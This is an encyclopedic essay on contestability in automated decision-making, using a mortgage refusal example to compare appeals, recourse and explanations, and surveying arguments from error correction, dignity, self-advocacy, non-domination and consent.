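# Contestability and human agency in automated decision-making

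## Automated decisions and the ways to challenge them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to help officials and employees make them. Banks use it to grant or refuse loans, public agencies to award or stop benefits, employers to sort job applications, and online platforms to remove posts and suspend accounts. Some of this software applies rules written in advance. Much of it relies on machine learning, in which a program builds a statistical model from records of past cases and uses it to estimate something about a new one. Institutions value these systems for their speed, low cost per case and consistency. The systems also make mistakes about individual people, who often cannot find out what went wrong.

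A decision system is contestable if affected people, meaning those the institution makes decisions about, can challenge a decision and get it changed if it is wrong. The institution is the public body or company that uses the system, and it is responsible for the decision even if it bought the software from someone else.

### A loan refusal, stage by stage

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe a woman, Aisha, who applies for a mortgage on her first house. The bank's automated system turns her down because an error makes her debt-to-income ratio look too high.

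The bank first collects data from Aisha's application form, its own accounts and a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. It cannot observe whether she will repay, so it relies on features, which are recorded facts that tend to go with repayment. Her file shows debt payments of 1,900 a month against an income of 4,000, a ratio of 47.5%. But those payments still include 600 a month for a car loan that she paid off in the spring, so her real ratio is 32.5%.

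A model then turns the features into a score, here an estimated probability of repayment of 0.74. The bank lends only when the score is above the threshold it has set, 0.80, so it refuses. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write this step as the rule "approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise refuse", where x̃ is the features on file, p̂ is the model's estimate and τ is the threshold. The marks over the letters are there because x̃ can differ from the true features x, as it does with the car loan, and p̂ can differ from the true probability p, roughly the share of people with those features who repay.

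A refusal can therefore be wrong in two senses. Freiesleben and colleagues call it epistemically incorrect if p(x) > τ, meaning that Aisha would have passed the bank's own threshold on her true features and true odds. They call it normatively incorrect if she would in fact have repaid. A refusal can be normatively incorrect without being epistemically incorrect. If a hundred applicants each have a true repayment chance of 0.70, a threshold of 0.80 excludes all of them, correctly by the bank's own standard, although about seventy would have repaid. For this reason, Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of τ as an ethical decision about how many such mistakes the institution will accept to avoid bad loans.

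Next the bank sends its decision. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan note in *Shaping Our Tools* that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to the key reasons. If the bank refuses Aisha, the seller may find another buyer, and she goes on renting or borrows elsewhere on worse terms. Because the bank never lends to her, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid the loan.

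Several parties have influenced this decision or still could. The developer, who may work for the bank or for a supplier, built the model. The bank chose to use it and set the threshold. If Aisha complains, a reviewer at the bank may look at the case again, and outside bodies such as an ombudsman, a regulator or a court may also become involved. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, studied views on challenging automated decisions in 65 submissions to a 2019 Australian government consultation. Respondents saw internal review as practical because the institution is usually best placed to reverse its own decision. Those who favoured external review wanted somebody independent of the institution to judge the decision.

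Nobody at the bank has looked at Aisha's application so far, so the refusal is a solely automated decision, meaning that no human with the power to change the result has considered the case. Suppose instead that the software only recommends refusal and a loan officer decides. Huang and Grote point out that Aisha then has a harder task, because she must find out both whether the score was sound and how the officer used it. The officer may have misused a good score or corrected for a bad one.

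The boundary between solely automated decisions and those with human involvement is unclear. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, discusses 2018 guidance from the European data protection authorities, under which a decision still counts as solely automated if the human involved has no real authority to assess and change it, as when an officer signs whatever appears on the screen. Sarra doubts that even formal authority is enough. An officer who overrules a system with a good record will have to explain to the employer why it failed in this one case, and so may always confirm its decisions. This is a plausible prediction about incentives, not a measurement. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, asks the related legal question of whether a right to human intervention should cover only decisions without any human involvement, or every decision that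 automated processing effectively shapes.

### What a refused applicant can ask for

People use several words loosely for what Aisha, or others on her behalf, might do next. It helps to ask what each action would change, and when.

| Response | What it changes | When | View of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | What Aisha knows | Usually after the decision | None; the refusal stands |
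| Appeal | The decision already made | After the decision | It may be wrong |
| Recourse | Her circumstances, and so the next decision | Before she applies again | It was right |
| Opt-out | Whether the bank uses her data, or software, to decide | Usually before the decision | None; the complaint is about the method |
| Routine oversight | The system, for all applicants | Continuously, with or without complaints | None about her case in particular |

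Recourse and appeal are the easiest to confuse, since Aisha wants the mortgage either way. Recourse means steps a person can take to change her circumstances and so get a better decision next time. An appeal is a request that the institution reconsider its decision and reverse it if it was wrong. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, someone who seeks recourse accepts that she would probably have defaulted and wants to change both that fact and the bank's decision, whereas someone who appeals believes she would have repaid and wants only the decision changed.

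The same piece of information can serve either purpose. Suppose the bank tells Aisha that it would have approved her with a ratio below 36%. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of a small change in her data that would have changed the decision. If the file is right, she has a target to work towards. But she can calculate that her ratio is 32.5%, which shows that the file is wrong. An applicant who missed this might spend a year paying down debts to qualify for a loan that the bank should already have granted. Huang and Grote object to offering recourse alone because the applicant then has to make the changes, even where the fault lies in the decision.

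They add that recourse assumes cooperation, with an applicant who trusts the bank's advice, while an appeal is adversarial. The bank may have reasons to prefer that she not find the error, since it could lose trust or face liability if she does.

An opt-out might only move Aisha's application from the software to a loan officer, who could read the same faulty file and refuse her again. Sarra makes a similar distinction in European law between objecting to the processing of one's data and contesting a decision that results from it. He also treats asking for a human to intervene and stating one's opinion as weaker than contesting. An employee who checks that the system ran properly and confirms the result has intervened, but has not addressed anything Aisha said. For Sarra, contesting means making an argued defence that somebody must answer and judge.

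Routine oversight, such as audits and monitoring, shows whether a model is reliable and fair across the whole population of applicants, but a model that passes every audit may still be wrong about an individual applicant such as Aisha. Huang and Grote classify this oversight as "justification" and note that it requires developers and institutions to show that a system deserves to be used, whereas in an appeal the affected person has to find the error.

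### What there is to dispute

The simplest thing to dispute is a fact about the person, such as Aisha's car loan. A reviewer can check it against a bank statement, correct the file and run the application again. Huang and Grote suggest the bank could do better by asking applicants to confirm their records, which would catch such errors without anyone having to infer them from an explanation.

Even when the data about a person are correct, the person may dispute what the model infers from them. In another of their examples, a hospital's model marks a man named Yaojun as at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. The model may be right about 95% of patients. To challenge its result, Yaojun has to show that he is among the other 5%, which takes medical knowledge that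 few patients have.

Disputes about the threshold are different because an applicant whose file and score of 0.78 are both accurate has no error to point to. She can only argue that the bank is too cautious in rejecting people with those odds, just as a student might argue that a school's cheating detector is set to allow too many false accusations. If the bank agrees, it has to lower the threshold for everyone or explain why she should be an exception.

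An affected person may also challenge the rule, meaning what the institution counts for or against people and what it is trying to achieve. Kyle Behm, whose case Huang and Grote take from the literature, lost out on low-skill service jobs because of his answers to personality tests, and correcting his file would not have helped him. The discrimination claim was that the tests had no bearing on the work and led employers to reject people with certain mental health conditions, in his case bipolar disorder.

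Finally, people can dispute whether a decision should be automated at all. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped exams, the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades. Students protested, partly over bias against poorer pupils and partly because, critics complained, they had no way to appeal. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) reports that after the protests the authorities dropped the algorithm and used teachers' grades instead.

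There is disagreement about how many of these five an institution should have to hear. Freiesleben and colleagues confine themselves to the first two because most disputes never reach a court, and in a negotiation the applicant does best to show that the institution has failed by its own standards, which it can hardly disown. But this approach gives her nothing to use against a bad standard. Many of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues read called for wider grounds, including a system's design, its training data and its effects on groups. Some of these also conceded that individuals would struggle to argue such points, and some proposed class actions, in which many people sue together.

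Even the narrow grounds for a challenge are of little use to someone who cannot see how the decision was made. In a case dating from 2014, Houston teachers challenged the use of an algorithmic performance measure to end their contracts. The company behind the measure claimed its equations, source code and decision rules as trade secrets, so the teachers could not tell how it had calculated their scores. According to Pursuit, they argued successfully that this breached their constitutional right to due process.

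### Where the idea comes from

Under the older idea of due process, the state may not take something important from a person without a fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court applied this idea to welfare, ruling that officials had to give recipients a hearing before cutting off payments because someone who lives on a benefit cannot wait for a later hearing. Recipients were entitled to notice with reasons, a chance to answer in person and question adverse witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker.

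That model assumes an official who applied a rule and can account for it. In "Technological Due Process" (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron described how software undermines this assumption. In a passage that Kluttz and colleagues quote, she warned that agencies unintentionally give programmers rulemaking power, since programmers can alter a policy when coding it. Officials who cannot see the coded rule do not notice that it differs from the official one. A benefit claimant may then lose under a rule that no legislature or agency adopted.

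European data protection law has restricted solely automated decisions since a 1995 directive. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union adopted in 2016, added an explicit right to contest them in Article 22. Sarra traces the verb "contest" to the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, when the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of their dispute, and argues on this basis that the right should be read as more than a right to complain.

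Designers then asked what a system needs to make challenges possible. Tad Hirsch and colleagues (2017) worked on software that rates how well psychotherapists conduct their sessions. They worried that managers would use the ratings as a blunt verdict, and proposed that therapists be able to trace a rating to its source, correct errors and record their disagreement. Almada generalised this idea as "contestability by design", arguing that institutions should treat the means of contesting a decision as a requirement at each stage of a system's life rather than add them at the end. In the same year, the Australian consultation paper made contestability an ethical principle in its own right. As far as Lyons and colleagues could tell, it was the first such framework to do so.

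This history has given the word "contestability" a narrow meaning and a broad one. The narrow meaning concerns reversing a single decision. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that an affected person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) adopts the broad meaning, in which a contestable system stays open and responsive to human intervention throughout its lifecycle.

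Huang and Grote prefer the narrow meaning because the information that justifies using a model on a whole population may be quite different from what one applicant needs, and separating the two goals helps in deciding which explanations or safeguards to develop. Some of the Australian submissions, however, warned against leaving correction to victims, who have to start every challenge themselves and can rarely detect discrimination from a single case. Both points are sound. The narrow meaning suits questions about what Aisha must know, who hears her appeal and when the bank must change its decision, but decisions about how to build, monitor and repair the system require the broad one. If the bank corrects Aisha's file but keeps importing paid-off loans from the credit bureau, its decision about her was contestable in the narrow sense, but the next applicant with an old car loan will have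 to challenge the same error.

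## What agency and dignity require of a decision-maker

If a bank refuses Aisha over a car loan she has already paid off, its mistake is an obvious reason to hear her appeal. It is harder to say whether the bank would owe her reasons and a hearing if it almost never made mistakes, or if it had already checked her case and found the refusal correct. Philosophers and legal theorists have offered several arguments that it would. These arguments start from different concerns (errors, dignity, agency and power) and support different duties, so an institution can fully satisfy one and still fall short on another.

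### Correcting errors

The simplest argument treats appeals as a tool:

1. A wrong decision about a loan, a benefit or a job can do serious harm.
2. Appeals reduce the number of wrong decisions at an acceptable cost.
3. Institutions should take affordable steps to avoid doing serious harm by mistake.
4. Therefore institutions should hear appeals.

The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), six years after *Goldberg*. It allowed officials to stop George Eldridge's disability benefit without first holding a hearing. The Court weighed his interest in the benefit, the risk of a mistake, how far an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. Since disability decisions rested largely on doctors' written reports, the Court thought an earlier hearing would add little.

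Appeals may not reduce mistakes if the system errs less often than the people who hear the appeals. Suppose a benefits system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and human reviewers decide 10% of cases wrongly. If they reviewed every refusal, they would fix 45 of the 50 mistakes but also reverse 95 of the 950 correct refusals, so the number of wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 100.

People who appeal are not a random sample, though. If 40 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, but only 100 of the correctly refused, the same reviewers correct 36 mistakes and add 10, so the total falls from 50 to 24. If q is the share of appealed decisions that are wrong and a is the reviewers' error rate, appeals reduce mistakes when q(1 − a) > (1 − q)a, which simplifies to q > a. Here q is 40 out of 140, or about 29%, and a is 10%. If claimants appealed at random, q would drop to 5% and the reviewers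 would add more mistakes than they corrected. Reviewers who are less accurate than the system overall can therefore still improve its results, as long as claimants have some idea whether the decision was wrong. This is a reason to give claimants explanations.

This calculation counts both kinds of mistake equally. If wrongly refusing a disabled claimant is three times as bad as wrongly paying someone, even reviewing all 1,000 refusals would be worthwhile, because 45 corrected refusals would outweigh 95 mistaken payments. A reviewer's error rate can also depend on the evidence. Someone who has seen Aisha's bank statement knows something that neither the model nor a reviewer with the same faulty file could know.

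Still, in some institutions q will stay below a and the two kinds of mistake will be about equally bad. The argument gives these institutions no reason to hear appeals, and they would do more good by spending the money on better data. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, make a similar argument about explanations. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. How rare they are must depend on the institution's other checks. A bank that asks every applicant to confirm her file will need explanations for this purpose less often than one that does not.

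### Dignity

On the argument from errors, Aisha matters to the appeal as a source of information about the bank's mistakes. If an overnight audit could find them all without her, the bank would have nothing to discuss with her. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, criticised the *Eldridge* test for leaving something out. In "Administrative Due Process: The Quest for a Dignitary Theory" (1981), he argued that courts should also ask what a procedure does to the people who go through it, whatever its results. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, gives a reason in "How Law Protects Dignity" (2012). Legal systems rely on people to understand rules and apply them to their own conduct, and a hearing lets a person put her own view of the facts and of what the rule means. An official deciding what to do about a dilapidated house has no such view to consider. Together these ideas give the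 following argument:

1. People can understand rules, apply them to themselves and answer for what they have done.
2. An institution that exercises serious power over someone, but gives her no reasons and no chance to reply, treats her as if she lacked these abilities.
3. Such treatment wrongs her even if the decision is correct.
4. Therefore the institution owes her reasons and a hearing, however accurate it is.

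Dignity here means a person's standing as someone to whom institutions owe reasons and a hearing. It would be circular to conclude from this definition alone that Aisha should have a hearing. Waldron avoids this circularity by starting from what people are able to do.

Suppose the bank's audit finds the old car loan overnight and Aisha wakes to an approval. She has had no hearing, but it is hard to see what she could complain about. Suppose instead that her file is accurate and the audit confirms the refusal, but the bank will neither tell her why nor listen to her. Then she does seem to have a complaint. Mashaw points out that people distinguish losing from being treated unfairly. The argument therefore mainly supports duties to people who lose. It concerns how the institution treats them. Whether a hearing makes them feel better is a separate question, which experiments can measure.

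To satisfy this duty, a hearing must be able to change the result. Sarra's employee, who merely confirms the refusal, does not treat Aisha as someone with anything to say. The dignitary argument therefore depends more on outcomes than it first appears to. The reviewer must be open to persuasion but need not be more accurate than the system.

Elanor Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2024) raises a different difficulty. In a passage that the blog downes.ca quotes, Taylor points out that asking for reasons treats the source of the decision as a rational being, which an automated system is not. Asking a model for its reasons would be as misguided as blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car.

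A natural reply to Taylor's objection is that Aisha is asking the bank for reasons. People there chose what to predict, which data to use and where to set the threshold, and they can explain those choices. They may have much less to say if she asks why her combination of features produced a score of 0.74. If the model is complex enough, they may be able to say only that scores like hers have proved reliable in the past. Taylor's objection is therefore a serious problem for the demand for reasons behind a single result, but not for the demand for reasons behind the rule. This matters for Samuel Dishaw's *The Right to a Justification* (2025), because Huang and Grote read him as requiring reasons for the particular decision.

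Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people need to understand why a decision is correct, and that this serves fairness, planning and contestability better than seeing how the algorithm works. A bank could show Aisha from her own record that she is a poor risk without tracing the model's calculation. But the reasons it gives may support the decision without having played any part in producing it. An applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know what led to her rejection, and a justification put together afterwards does not tell her.

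Another answer is to change what the software does. *Accuracy is not all you need!*, a 2026 paper on the reasons to require AI explainability, recommends against systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. On this view, opaque models may still support even high-risk decisions if they are used in a way that lets someone explain the decision itself.

### Informed self-advocacy

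In 2009 Washington, D.C., began using a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) uses cases like this one to make the best-known argument for such a right.

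She relies on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights as limits on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. A proposed limit has to protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject. Her argument then runs:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules.
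2. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
4. Institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore people have a right to explanation.

The right applies to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, because the institutions can coerce them or control something as important as credit. Someone who needs a mortgage has to deal with banks, whatever she consented to on the form.

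Self-advocacy involves having some influence over the rules, adjusting one's conduct to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account when they apply the rules wrongly or unfairly. Vredenburgh argues that these activities require different information. To influence a rule or dispute its application, people need a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. To meet the rule, they need a causal explanation of what generally brings about the outcome it rewards. A bank would give Aisha a normative explanation if it told her that it refuses applicants with a ratio above 36% because heavily indebted borrowers default more often. It would give her a causal explanation if it told her what generally helps borrowers keep up their repayments. A counterfactual explanation would identify a change that raises her score, but that change might not make her more likely to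 repay.

Vredenburgh argues that most people need an explanation to contest a decision, even when they have evidence of wrongdoing. Kyle Behm never received an explanation for his rejections, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most people in Kyle's position whose fathers are not lawyers would not have complained, because someone outside the field cannot easily see what is objectionable about a particular measure. An applicant who knows that an employer rejected her over her credit score may not know that the employer is using it as a stand-in for trustworthiness, let alone that it is a doubtful one, so she may not see what to dispute.

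An explanation of the general rule can be enough for people to correct a mistaken decision. The Australian government's automated search for overpaid benefits, known as Robodebt, spread a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. If someone earned 1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half, averaging would give her an income of 500 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and the system would calculate that she owed money. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without learning anything more about their own cases. But Robodebt's rule fits in one sentence, so the example gives less reassurance about a model that combines hundreds of features.

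### Planning, options and understanding

Other accounts of agency (a person's ability to form aims, act on them and affect what happens to her) cover more than the decision itself. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, in *The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), stress that people plan over years. Aisha may want the house so that she can live near a job or a school, and those aims depend on the mortgage. As Huang and Grote summarise the argument, people can only carry out such plans if the institutions around them are regular, understandable and open to correction. Institutions that control important steps in those plans should therefore tell people how to avoid an unfavourable decision next time.

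This argument is usually made for recourse, but it also supports appeals. Vredenburgh observes that making long-term plans is rational only if one can be reasonably confident of getting mistakes corrected. If banks often recorded debts that people didn't owe and never removed them, Aisha would have no reason to spend two years paying off her real ones. The argument also gives banks a reason to keep their decision criteria stable, which the other arguments mostly don't. A bank that changes its model every month may become more accurate but still reject applicants who did exactly what it had told them to do earlier.

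Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien, in *From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022), ask what makes a recommendation worth having. They use the capability approach, a theory of wellbeing that distinguishes what people do and are, such as having a home, from the real options open to them. As Huang and Grote describe the paper, advice extends a person's options only if she can act on it and if the alternatives are varied enough to suit different circumstances. On the bank's faulty figures, Aisha would need a monthly income of about 5,280 instead of 4,000 to bring her ratio down to 36%. That statement is true, but it gives her no new option if she cannot earn that much.

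By this argument, if no advice would help, an institution cannot meet the demand by explaining itself more clearly, and somebody may have to create another route. From a different starting point, Vredenburgh similarly thinks that when there are very few ways to obtain something people badly need, it is sometimes better to add more than to coach everyone to compete for the existing ones. It is less clear that one bank, rather than the state, should have a duty to do this.

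A teacher who loses her job just before retirement might have no wish to appeal or to teach again, so an explanation would be of no practical use to her. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, in *What we informationally owe each other* (2021), distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, which includes the ability to form one's own beliefs and attitudes about one's situation. Without an explanation, the teacher cannot tell whether she taught badly or the measure was poor, so on this view she still has a claim to one. This claim is easier to meet than the others because it requires no appeal body and no personal plan for improvement.

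### The dispute over a right to explanation

Critics say that defenders of the right apply a double standard. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), point out that human decision-makers are opaque too. Nobody expects a judge to describe what went on in her brain, and the reasons people sincerely give for their choices are often inaccurate. Karlan and Kugelberg argue that there is no good reason to require more justification for some automated decisions than for similar policies in the social and natural sciences.

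Many defenders accept the principle behind this objection but draw a different conclusion from it. In *Explanation and agency*, Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen (2022) defend a "symmetry thesis", which holds that machines raise no special reason for a right to explanation. They argue that people have a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect them and that they do not understand, whether or not those choices are automated. Vredenburgh likewise applies her argument to bureaucracies, and her first example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. Consistency could then mean holding officials to a higher standard rather than lowering the standard for software. The charge of a double standard applies only to people who want the inner details of a model but would accept a sentence or two from a loan officer.

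The objection from cost is stronger. A useful explanation must be both true and intelligible, but a simple account of a complicated model may leave out what mattered, and most people could not follow a full one. Tailoring each explanation to its recipient would solve this, but the institution would have to collect more data about everyone and spend heavily on delivering the explanations. Vredenburgh responds by limiting what people are entitled to: a high-level description of the rules and free help from experts. For an opaque model, a developer can build a simpler one with explicit rules and test whether the two agree on new cases.

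A simpler model that summarizes the original may agree with it for nearly everyone but differ for unusual applicants, who most need an explanation. Vredenburgh concedes that such summaries can also create an illusion of understanding. In hard cases, she would decide according to the stakes. She would prohibit a system that imposes serious harms or withholds entitlements if people cannot learn how to comply with its rules. For a system that distributes benefits, such as a single job among many, rougher explanations may be enough so long as applicants are equally well informed.

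Vredenburgh points to existing duties as evidence that the costs are tolerable. Under British guidance, employers should have clear rules and keep records of the reasons for disciplinary action, and US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. These duties are good evidence that institutions can afford to give brief reasons, but weaker evidence that they can afford free experts, who would be the expensive part. Huang and Grote, who also want caseworkers, leave open how much cost is tolerable.

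Yet without the experts much of the proposal fails, because many people could not use what they were told. Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo argue in *A Minimalist Account of the Right to Explanation* (2025) that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field. They prefer a model closer to medicine, in which independent institutions establish that a system is safe. Taylor would shift attention to how such systems affect society. Huang and Grote reply that all such alternatives leave out the individual's agency, although Grote also co-wrote the paper favouring the medical model. The medical comparison may not even favour the critics, because after a regulator approves a drug for a population, a doctor still asks whether a particular patient is allergic to it. Indiana's welfare claimants lost the equivalent of that doctor when the state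 automated eligibility. A state senator said that people who received a notice saying "failure to cooperate" had once been able to ring a caseworker and learn which signature was missing, but had nobody to call after the change.

Some philosophers want decision-makers to explain themselves but doubt that self-advocacy is the right basis for requiring it. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, both in what they take into account and in how they act on it, and that opaque systems sometimes violate these duties. If so, a bank that cannot tell what its model relied on may have wronged Aisha before she asks any questions, whether or not she could use the answers. This account fits the retiring teacher's case better than self-advocacy does. It also places the duty earlier, when an institution chooses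 a system.

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that an explanation must be reliable and open to independent checking to serve self-advocacy. They argue that these demands conflict with deciding well in what they call open-ended environments, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria and cannot set them in advance. For instance, a panel choosing a research director may learn what it is looking for only by comparing candidates, and would choose worse if it had to commit to criteria that anyone could verify. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation, and that where people should get full explanations, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust.

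Much then depends on how many important decisions are open-ended. Eligibility for a benefit is not, because legislators have set the conditions, so the objection has little force in the cases where Vredenburgh's argument is strongest. Senior appointments often are open-ended. Mortgages fall in between, since the bank fixes its aim and threshold in advance but uses a model to find which features predict repayment. The objection counts against a right to full explanations in all cases, but it does not show that a benefits agency may keep its rules secret. Karlan and Kugelberg go further and reject even a right to a high-level explanation of a whole system, because they think the popular versions of that right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people want from them. The last reason is the most open to dispute, because it depends on whether the alternatives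 would let Aisha do anything about her own case.

### Power and public justification

Even a well-informed person may remain dependent on the goodwill of whoever decides. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines freedom as the absence of domination. His standard illustration is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, since the master could interfere whenever he chose. Applied to automated decisions, the argument is:

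1. People are unfree to the extent that someone else has uncontrolled power over their important choices.
2. An institution has such power if it can refuse people what they need and they have no effective way to challenge it.
3. Good decisions do not remove this power, because the institution could start to decide differently.
4. Therefore institutions with such power must be open to effective challenge, even if they are accurate and well-meaning.

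Pettit holds that effective challenge requires a basis for objecting, a channel for the objection and a forum that will hear it properly. A bank that can ignore complaints and has its own staff judge them all does not meet this standard, because it controls the check on its own power. The argument therefore supports review by ombudsmen, tribunals and courts.

Whether a private lender dominates anyone depends on the market. If ten banks judge applicants differently, Aisha can leave any one of them for another. If all ten buy the same score, she can't avoid it by switching banks, and an error in it will affect her application at each one. Vredenburgh observes that requiring banks to use several scoring models would make a personal explanation of any one model less important. Variety among institutions can thus partly substitute for an appeal, but it doesn't help a benefit claimant who has only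 one agency to deal with.

Theorists of public justification ask what entitles an institution to use its rules at all. Reuben Binns's *Algorithmic accountability and public reason* (2018) starts from the liberal idea that people in a diverse society disagree about religion, morality and much else, so those who exercise power over them should justify it by principles they can share. Decision-makers who use algorithms should then be able to justify the outputs by such principles. Ofqual therefore needed both evidence that a school's past results helped to predict its pupils' grades and a principle on which a strong pupil at a weak school could accept a lower grade because of the school's record. Such a principle is difficult to find.

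Seth Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern must exercise their power in a way that people can widely know about and, if need be, challenge. Opaque systems may make this impossible. The requirement can answer the objection that laypeople cannot understand models because it concerns the public as a whole, and journalists, auditors and legislators can examine a system on everyone's behalf. For the same reason, it gives limited support to individual explanations, since an agency could publish and defend its rules in full and still send Aisha a letter without reasons.

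*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) treats legitimacy sociologically, as the widespread belief among those subject to power that it is rightful. Abiri argues that accuracy alone does not produce this belief, citing social media as evidence. Platforms gave people far more scope to speak and organise, yet the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules. Meta responded with an Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions much as a court would. Abiri thinks such bodies can help legitimate how a company moderates speech, but not its power to do so. His question differs from Binns and Lazar's, since people may accept an unjust system or reject a fair one. But his point about the Board holds on either view, because a company that grants every deserving appeal has still written the rules alone.

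### Where the demands part

| Argument | Accuracy | Reasons | A hearing | Power to change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | The whole aim | If they help people spot mistakes | If it removes more harm than it adds | If the rule produces errors |
| Dignity | Not sufficient | Yes, for those who lose | Yes, before someone open to persuasion | Not directly |
| Self-advocacy | Not sufficient | The rule, its grounds and how to meet it | Yes, with free expert help | A say in the rule |
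| Planning | Needed, along with stability | What to change before applying again | To correct mistakes that upset plans | Fair warning of changes |
| Capabilities | Not sufficient | Several realistic options | Only as one route among others | If no realistic option exists |
| Non-domination | Not sufficient | Enough to form an objection | Yes, before someone the institution does not control | Yes |
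| Public justification | Needed, with public evidence | Principles that people can share | Not necessarily for each person | Yes, through public bodies |

Suppose a benefits agency finds that its reviewers do more harm than good even on the cases people choose to appeal. If only errors mattered, it should close the appeal office and spend the money on better records. Under both the dignitary argument and Pettit's, closing the office would be wrong. The agency might keep the hearings but let reviewers reverse a decision only when the claimant brings new evidence or shows that the agency misapplied its rule. This limit would prevent many mistaken reversals and still leave claimants a real chance to persuade someone. It would not help a claimant who objects that the rule itself is unfair.

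Giving reasons can also conflict with accuracy. An agency might have to choose between an opaque model that errs in 4% of cases and a simple points system that errs in 5%. In 100,000 decisions, the simple system makes 1,000 more mistakes. But claimants can check their own points, and if their appeals correct over 1,000 more mistakes than appeals against the opaque model would, the simple system ends up more accurate. If they do not, the agency has to decide how many extra mistakes it will accept so that people can understand and respond to its decisions, and none of the arguments determines that number.

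The arguments differ most on whether a person can contest the rule itself. The applicant whose accurate score was 0.78 can receive honest reasons, a patient hearing and good advice for next year, but the bank will still refuse her because its threshold is 0.80. The arguments from errors and dignity give her little ground to complain. To dispute the threshold, she has to claim a say in how the bank sets it, and only the arguments from self-advocacy, non-domination and public justification clearly support that claim.

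## When consent can justify an automated decision

An institution might try to meet all of these demands by arguing that the person agreed to an automated decision. Aisha's mortgage form may have included a box accepting automated assessment, and if she ticked it, the bank can argue that she has no complaint about the method. Whether this argument succeeds depends on what consent can justify and on whether ticking the box counted as consent.

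In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd describes consent as a power to create rights for other people. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, quotes her examples of consent turning a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a handshake. A dinner guest enters the house just as a trespasser would, but does no wrong because the host gave permission.

Consent can justify an act only if the act would otherwise wrong the person. An employer does not need an applicant's permission to turn him down, but it may need permission to record and analyse his voice or, if the arguments from dignity and self-advocacy are right, to decide without giving him reasons or a hearing. Withholding consent does not entitle him to the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* makes a similar point about organ waiting lists, where refusing to wait does not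 give a patient a right to the next organ.

### The conditions of valid consent

Most accounts of consent come from medicine. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) report in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that the literature usually lists five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. They think the list works better for hospital rules than as a definition, because a doctor who needs an operation may already know the risks and can give informed consent without any disclosure. They define informed consent as intentionally authorising someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. The authorisation can be broad or narrow, but merely going along with something does not count, as when a child submits to a spanking from the school principal.

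Faden and Beauchamp contrast this with consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. Under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form counted as valid consent even if the patient had not understood it, as long as a reasonable person would have. They reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, but the contrast applies equally to a ticked box on an application form.

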